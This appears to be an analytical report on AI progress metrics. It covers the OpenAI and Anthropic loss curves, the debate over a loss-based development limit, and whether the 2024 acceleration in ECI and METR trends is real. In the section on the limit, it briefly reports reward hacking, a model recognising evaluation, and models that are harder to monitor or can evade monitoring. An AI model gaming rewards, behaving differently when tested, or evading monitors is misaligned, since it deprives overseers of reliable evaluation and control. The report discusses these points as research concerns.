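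When test text leaks into the training data, loss falls without any gain in ability. If a model with an average loss of 0.91 had memorised 2% of the tokens in OpenAI's test code, its loss on those tokens would be close to zero and its average would fall by about 0.018, nearly three quarters of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Developers try to prevent this by testing on *held-out* text, which they keep out of training. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that the GPT-4.5 team preferred internal code to public benchmarks for this reason.

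Keeping the exact text out of training doesn't make the test neutral. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train with more emphasis on code, which could lower their loss on code more than on other text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, and the choice of text barely affected his results. That makes Ord's explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out for OpenAI, whose training mix is secret.

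Changes in formatting can also break the series. If a model was trained on files that begin with their name and folder, leaving out those lines makes the start of each file harder to predict. The amount of earlier text the model can see also matters, since a name is easier to predict once it has appeared. Bits per byte corrects for neither, so testers have to keep both constant or rerun the old models under the new conditions.

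### The curves from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's chief scientist published the first record of prediction loss across model generations on 22 November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki wanted to give other developers a common measure, even though the figures would help competitors. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes the data as covering 13 models tested on a fixed held-out set from OpenAI's codebase. It fits two straight lines to the released models, with loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

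Kaplan answered on 4 December with Anthropic's curve. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on his article, gives figures for Claude models since March 2023 and for three unreleased ones. Some points from the two curves are:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | about 0.99 | Claude 1 (March 2023) | 0.313 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | about 0.91 | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 0.295 |
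| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 0.876 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 0.279 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 0.761 | Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 0.237 |
| Internal model (November 2026) | 0.732 | Internal model (November 2026) | 0.225 |

Anthropic's figures are about a third of OpenAI's, but this doesn't mean its models predict better. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's explanation that each company uses its own data and units. The units alone could account for the gap. A token of code often covers three or four bytes, so a loss per byte would be about a third or a quarter of the same model's loss per token. The gap could also arise if Anthropic measured loss on more predictable code.

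oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that only the slopes of the two curves can be compared, but even that needs care. Between March 2023 and November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.178 and Anthropic's by 0.088, so OpenAI seems to have improved twice as much. In percentages, OpenAI's fell by 20% and Anthropic's by 28%, so Anthropic seems to be ahead. Percentages cancel out a difference in units, but not a difference in how predictable the two texts are. The timing of a bend in each curve is safer to compare, and both curves fall faster in 2026 than they did in 2023 and 2024.

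One outside company, Microsoft, has a figure on OpenAI's scale. 字母榜 reports that Microsoft's MAI-2 base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, said the direct comparison was possible because the two companies share a tokenizer. He called Microsoft's access to the test data a special case and suggested using bits per byte for future comparisons between companies.

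OpenAI and Anthropic could link their prediction-loss curves without exchanging any code. Each would run the same open-weight base models on its own private text and publish the results, giving the two curves common reference points.

### Equal loss and unequal capability

Kaplan also set the losses beside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 gives these values, and oaoage gives the same ones with slightly more rounding:

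| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The index rose by 10.5 points over the eight months in which the three Sonnet models came out. That is about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the 13.6 that Anthropic gave for its longer trend. A chart of loss would have shown no progress, because the gains came from training after the base model. Similarly, o1 and o3 scored far above GPT-4o with almost the same loss.

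GPT-4.5 is the more awkward case because it predicts OpenAI's code better than o3 does but scores 12 points lower on the index. A smaller reversal occurs among Anthropic's 2026 models. The unreleased model from August has a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower index score (175.8 against 177.4), although the 1.6-point gap may be noise.

The index may also exaggerate o3's lead over GPT-4.5 in general ability, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and these are also the easiest tasks to turn into benchmarks. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations but OpenAI's in public ones, so comparisons within one company are more reliable than comparisons between the two.

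Ivanov estimated how much progress in capability is not reflected in lower loss. For 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he predicted the Epoch Capabilities Index from each model's release date and its base model's loss, adjusted for the tokenizer. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that pace (95% interval 35 to 75%) was possible without a fall in loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this figure applies to closed models, and the figure could change if developers had a reason to hold loss constant.

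*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* examines thousands of public models and finds that teams with equal training budgets can produce models with very different abilities because of what they do after pretraining. But for most tasks, the best result achievable on a given budget was stable over time. Mathematical reasoning was the main exception, which fits the view that reinforcement learning has had its largest effects there.

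### The argument over a common limit

The two companies disagree mainly about loss as a basis for policy. Pachocki argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, "training a compressor (or, equivalently, predictor)" on a very large body of text. He sees progress in compression as the key to understanding progress in AI, and he proposes loss as "a metric to compare between model developers". Developers would use it, along with other measurements, to set common limits that they would not cross until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

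Loss is practical for comparing model generations because it puts broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning starts. It might also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. According to 字母榜, Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, though he doesn't know what they will be. He accepts that step-by-step reasoning can greatly increase a model's abilities without lowering its loss.

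Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His first objection to a limit based on loss is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. A rule forbidding any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

His second objection is that developers could raise the measured loss with almost no harm to their products. As 机器之心 relates, they could change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or let the test's format diverge from that of the training data. The finished product could be just as good after reinforcement learning, and customers don't pay for low loss. Lowering a score like the ECI is harder, because a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter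 Z, which would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be very capable.

This objection applies less to records already published, since no limit existed when the companies trained those models. But adopting a limit would change the companies' incentives and could break the series at the date of adoption, even if the text and tokenizer stayed the same.

Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Flaws in the reward can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal. Among four Claude models given the same later training, the larger ones did better on an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly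 because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. He also acknowledges OpenAI's finding that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and track it alongside what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki also wants measurements other than loss, so the disagreement is over how much weight to give it. Ivanov's estimate suggests that a limit on loss alone could at most halve the speed of progress, if his result for open-weight models also holds for the leading closed ones.

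## Whether joined series can show that progress is speeding up

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizons both seem to rise faster from 2024, and OpenAI's loss curve seems to fall faster from early 2026. These changes in slope may come from the models, but they can also come from the scale used to measure them. A claim that progress has sped up depends more on the scale than a claim that one model is better than another.

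### Four claims and what they need from a scale

| Claim | Example | What the scale must get right |
|---|---|---|
| One model is better | GPT-5 beats GPT-4 | The order of the models |
| The gap has a certain size | GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The size of a unit in that part of the scale |
| Progress has a certain rate | The frontier gains 14 points a year | The average size of a unit over the whole rise |
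| Progress has sped up | The rate has doubled | Units of equal size early and late in the series |

Stretching the whole scale evenly can't create an acceleration, but uneven stretching can. Suppose four models come out a year apart, and three scales rank them in the same order:

| Year | Scale A | Scale B (2 to the power of A) | Scale C (log₂ of A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
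| 3 | 3 | 8 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 2 |

Progress is steady on scale A, doubles in pace every year on scale B, and slows down on scale C. All three scales rank the models in the same order, so knowing which model is better doesn't help to choose a scale.

How large a gain in time horizon looks depends on whether it is measured in minutes or doublings. Gregory Lewis, who argued in August 2026 that no measure of AI capability has equal units, compares Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which have time horizons of 293 and 719 minutes. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than the entire rise from zero to Opus 4.5. In doublings, the gain is 1.3, compared with 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. METR plots horizons on a log scale, which amounts to choosing doublings as the unit.

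### The bend in 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace in the capability scores they had fitted to 38 benchmarks. They used only frontier models, those that beat every earlier model at release. The best-fitting change point was in spring 2024. The frontier gained 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 units a year afterward. The ratio of 1.95 was just below the threshold of 2 that they had set for reporting an acceleration.

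Epoch AI repeated the analysis on the published index, with a record that ran from December 2021 to December 2025. For each of 5,000 possible dates T, a computer fitted

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T),

where t is the release date, b is the rate before the bend and b + c is the rate after it. It then kept the date that gave the smallest squared errors. The result was a bend on 8 April 2024, with rates of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration, of about 40%, in October 2024.

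A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared the two using AIC and BIC, which reward a close fit but penalise extra parameters. Both favoured the bend, with evidence ratios of 13.5 and 5.7. These ratios probably overstate the evidence, because the date of the bend was chosen from 5,000 candidates and can fit noise more easily than an ordinary parameter can.

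The size of the change is also uncertain. Only 17 of the 149 models set a record, and resampling the data gave a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two rates. Rescaling could remove the bend, but the distortion would have to be large, with each point below about 127 (the frontier in April 2024) representing 1.85 times as much improvement as each point above it.

### Why the bend comes before the reasoning models

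Epoch AI connects the acceleration with *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. But the first of these, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on 12 September 2024. That was five months after the estimated date of the bend and later than its 90% interval, which ends in August.

The method may explain the mismatch. In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, and found gains of 14 and 6 points a year, respectively. Lines fitted to the scores in its table are about 5 points apart in September 2024. Their slopes differ by 8 points a year, so they cross about 5/8 of a year earlier, near the start of 2024. A method that requires one unbroken line can't show a sudden jump in September, so it starts the steeper line too early.

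The same table also supports another explanation, which is that progress may have picked up before reasoning models arrived. The rate of 6 points a year depends heavily on GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023. Nearly a year later, Claude 3 Opus set the next record for a model without reasoning at 126.5. Over the following year that record rose to 137.6, a rate of about 11 points a year. Measuring from the end of a plateau exaggerates this rate, and GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1.

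### Testing other curves

An acceleration can take forms other than a single bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fits each curve to the early part of a series, measures how well the curve predicts the next six months, then adds one observation and repeats. This is a better test than closeness of fit, because a flexible curve that has adapted to noise tends to predict badly.

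On three of the four measures in the analysis (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons and an index built from mathematics benchmarks), separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. However, several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data don't establish whether the change was sudden or gradual.

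The fourth measure, an index based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained their models for the benchmark's unusual conditions, which allow five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real acceleration. *WeirdML Time Horizons* finds that a single curve fits results from June 2023 to February 2026 very well, but it adds little independent evidence because it uses the same family of tasks.

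The three measures that agree are not independent either. The mathematics index uses MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, which are all part of the ECI, and the current ECI includes METR's time horizons. All three measures also concentrate on mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

The number of releases can affect the result too. If a developer splits one large improvement into ten small releases, a fit that counts every release gives that period more weight. Epoch AI therefore repeated the analysis with values interpolated for every day between records, and its main conclusions held.

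A faster pace since 2024 may not last. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending and can no longer expand so quickly. The ECI had shown no such slowdown by June 2026, and its frontier had risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's analysis.

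### How often the method raises a false alarm

Ho and colleagues used artificial data to test how quickly their method would detect an acceleration. They generated models whose capability rose by about 0.55 units a year at first and then faster, along with 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They then estimated the capabilities from the scores alone, fitted a line with one bend to the frontier, and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the two slopes passed a threshold.

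With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if every model sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection, which took about four times as long when noise rose from half the baseline level to four times the baseline. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect.

This speed came with a high rate of false alarms. When the artificial models improved at a constant pace, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation window.

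Short windows make such errors likely. Suppose five frontier models are released at even intervals over three months, and each capability estimate has a standard error of 0.05 units. The slope of a line fitted to the five points then has a standard error of 0.25 units a year. If the true rate is 0.55 units a year, an estimated rate of 1.1 is only about two standard errors too high, and testing many possible dates for the bend gives many chances to find a bend by luck.

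An alarm is therefore only moderate evidence. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% belief that progress has sped up, and the method catches 90% of real accelerations. After an alarm, the probability is

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.38) = 37%.

It would be 62% with the lowest false-alarm rate in the tests and 29% with the highest. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

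The 38% figure doesn't apply directly to the 2024 result, which rests on 20 months of data after the bend rather than two or three. But the simulation leaves out a possible source of error. People write real benchmarks in response to the latest models, while the simulated benchmarks became harder at a steady pace regardless of what the models could do.

### Lewis's argument that two measures share one artefact

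Lewis distinguishes a test score from the ability behind it. A student who gets six questions out of ten right hasn't shown 50% more mathematical ability than one who gets four. Fitting a curve to many tests, as the ECI does, doesn't solve this, because the assumed shape of the curve determines which differences in ability count as equal.

He thinks the choice of one common curve matters little for the broad trend, since replacing every model's ECI with its rank gives almost the same result, with a correlation of about 0.97. He objects mainly to the assumption that all benchmarks have curves of the same shape, differing only in position and slope. Chess puzzles, science questions and long programming tasks may relate to general ability in different ways. If newer benchmarks have curves of a different shape, the fit can make steady progress look like an acceleration, or hide a real one.

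This matters more because the mix of benchmarks has changed. Many of those added from 2024 onwards test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Developers were improving the same skills at the time, so the index may have shifted towards the new models' strengths just as those models appeared. Lewis finds that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and about twice as steep when the fit has no penalty on large values.

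The steeper slopes are weak evidence for his explanation, as he acknowledges. The fit already accounts for them, and on a steep benchmark a given rise in score counts as a smaller gain in capability. A steep slope may simply mean that a test's questions are similar in difficulty.

Lewis thinks METR's time horizons have a similar problem. The current suite combines 66 very short tasks with 162 longer ones, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). A long task resembles a chain of short actions that must all succeed. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 36% of 20-step tasks, and one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 67%. Long tasks should therefore separate models more sharply than short ones, but METR's curve for each model has the same slope for both.

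Suppose one unit of true ability adds 1 to the log-odds of success on short tasks and 1.5 on long ones. Steady improvement would then appear to speed up by as much as 50% as long tasks came to dominate the estimate, which is enough to account for the 40% acceleration in time horizons. The ECI and time horizons would then agree because both had come to be based on tests that suit reasoning models, so neither would be independent evidence for the other.

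The change of task type does not explain the timing of the bend well. GPT-4 already had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, well beyond the short tasks and 19 months before the estimated bend in October 2024. Models like GPT-4 sometimes fail short tasks, so these tasks still affect their estimates, and the change of task type could have influenced the trend gradually. It is less clear why it would produce a bend at that date.

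WeirdML's steady trend doesn't settle whether progress is speeding up. Lewis treats it as a rough control because it is a single benchmark with a shallow slope and no acceleration. But its trend would also be steady if developers didn't train for WeirdML's conditions, as Epoch AI suggests.

### Replies and refits

A reader responded to Lewis with three ways to test the bend:

1. Refit the index with curves of other shapes.
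2. Score each model only on benchmarks that are older than the model.
3. Let a benchmark's slope differ between models that came out before it and after it.

Lewis expects the acceleration to survive the first test and weaken only slightly in the second. He wouldn't count that result as proof that the acceleration is real, because he doubts that data alone can separate a distorted measure from a true trend. But if the acceleration disappeared under a different curve, he would treat that as much stronger evidence against it.

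In the closest published refit, Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a clipped straight line, but they don't report whether the bend remains. Neither they nor Epoch AI reports a refit that uses only older benchmarks.

The choice of curve probably matters most for scores near the top and bottom of a benchmark. Under the S-shaped curve, a rise from 27% to 88% takes 3 times the capability gain of a rise from 27% to 50%, close to the 2.7 times under the straight line. A rise from 88% to 98% takes 1.9 times the gain of the rise from 27% to 50% under the S-shaped curve, but only 0.4 times under the straight line. If the acceleration still appeared after removing scores above 90% or below 10%, the choice of curve would be an unlikely cause.

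Using only older benchmarks has drawbacks too. New models are more likely to have saturated them, which makes progress look slower, and more likely to have seen the questions in training, which makes it look faster. This approach would be most informative for benchmarks that have secret questions and on which new models still score well below the maximum.

Lewis also suggests that the abilities that matter most at higher levels may depend more on reasoning. If so, an index that shifts towards reasoning tests follows the ability people care about, and the acceleration is real in that sense. Better statistics can't settle this, because it depends on what people mean by capability.

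### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They fitted

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t),

where α is the system's ability, t is the human time and β is a slope that all systems share. The function f converts human time to difficulty. METR's assumption makes f a straight line, but they used a *spline*, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, and required only that it never fall.

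A second version gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around the curve, and allows related tasks to resemble each other. It also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts to end the same way. When a system tried a task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Ten attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of ten tasks.

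The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder for AI than one that takes a few minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The spline also predicts better than the straight line. Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly held back a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Both versions of the spline were more accurate on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the difference was within the margin of error.

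The time horizon can appear to accelerate while ability grows steadily if difficulty barely rises over some range of human time. Suppose difficulty usually rises by one unit for each tenfold increase in human time, but by only 0.2 units in total between 2 and 30 minutes. If ability grows by one unit a year, the horizon usually grows tenfold a year, but it grows 15-fold, from 2 to 30 minutes, in about ten weeks. The horizon of actual frontier models passed through this range between early 2023 and late 2024, just before and during the disputed change of pace.

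However, the flat stretch probably didn't cause the bend in METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities α without converting them to minutes, and after a linear rescaling they nearly matched METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's straight-line fit uses each system's results on tasks of all lengths, so a flat stretch in the middle has little effect on it. METR's horizons therefore track ability, measured in log-odds, more closely than they track the true length of task a system can complete half the time, and a bend in the horizons would also appear in the abilities.

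This weakens one argument that the acceleration is an artefact, but not Lewis's. The spline model gives all tasks the same slope β, so it doesn't test whether long tasks separate models more sharply than short ones. It also doesn't show how difficulty changes with human time beyond 30 hours, the longest in the data. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could become flat or steep again beyond that point, so METR's newer, longer tasks need to be checked separately before anyone uses them to infer a change of pace.

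### Telling a real acceleration from a break

Running the older models on the newer benchmarks would show most directly whether progress sped up or the change of benchmarks only made it look that way. Suppose the models of 2022 to early 2024 improved by 8 points a year on the older benchmarks, and later models improved by 15 points a year on the newer ones. If the older models also seem to improve by 15 points a year on the newer benchmarks, the change of benchmarks caused the apparent speedup. If they still improve by 8, progress did speed up. The newer benchmarks would need some easy questions, so that the older models don't all score close to zero.

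METR's 2026 revision can't be the source of the acceleration in time horizons, because they have grown about 1.5 times as fast since 2024 as since 2023 on both the old suite and the new one. But both suites mix very short tasks with longer ones. Fitting the trend to the longer tasks alone, before and after October 2024, would test Lewis's explanation. The 102 tasks that METR left unchanged would be especially useful for this second check.

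Measures that share no tests with the ECI or METR would provide the strongest support for an acceleration. OpenAI's prediction loss is one, but it shows no bend in 2024. This is only weak evidence against an acceleration, because a base model's loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. It suggests that any speed-up in 2024 came mainly from later training rather than from faster progress in pretraining.

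Revenue is another independent measure. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. But total growth can speed up even if no company's growth does. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so total growth rises as Anthropic's share of revenue rises. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

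The same effect can steepen a capability trend that follows only the best model at each date. When a fast-improving developer overtakes a slower one, the trend starts to rise faster, even though neither developer has changed pace. Fitting a separate trend for each developer, using the same tests throughout, would show whether this happened in 2024.
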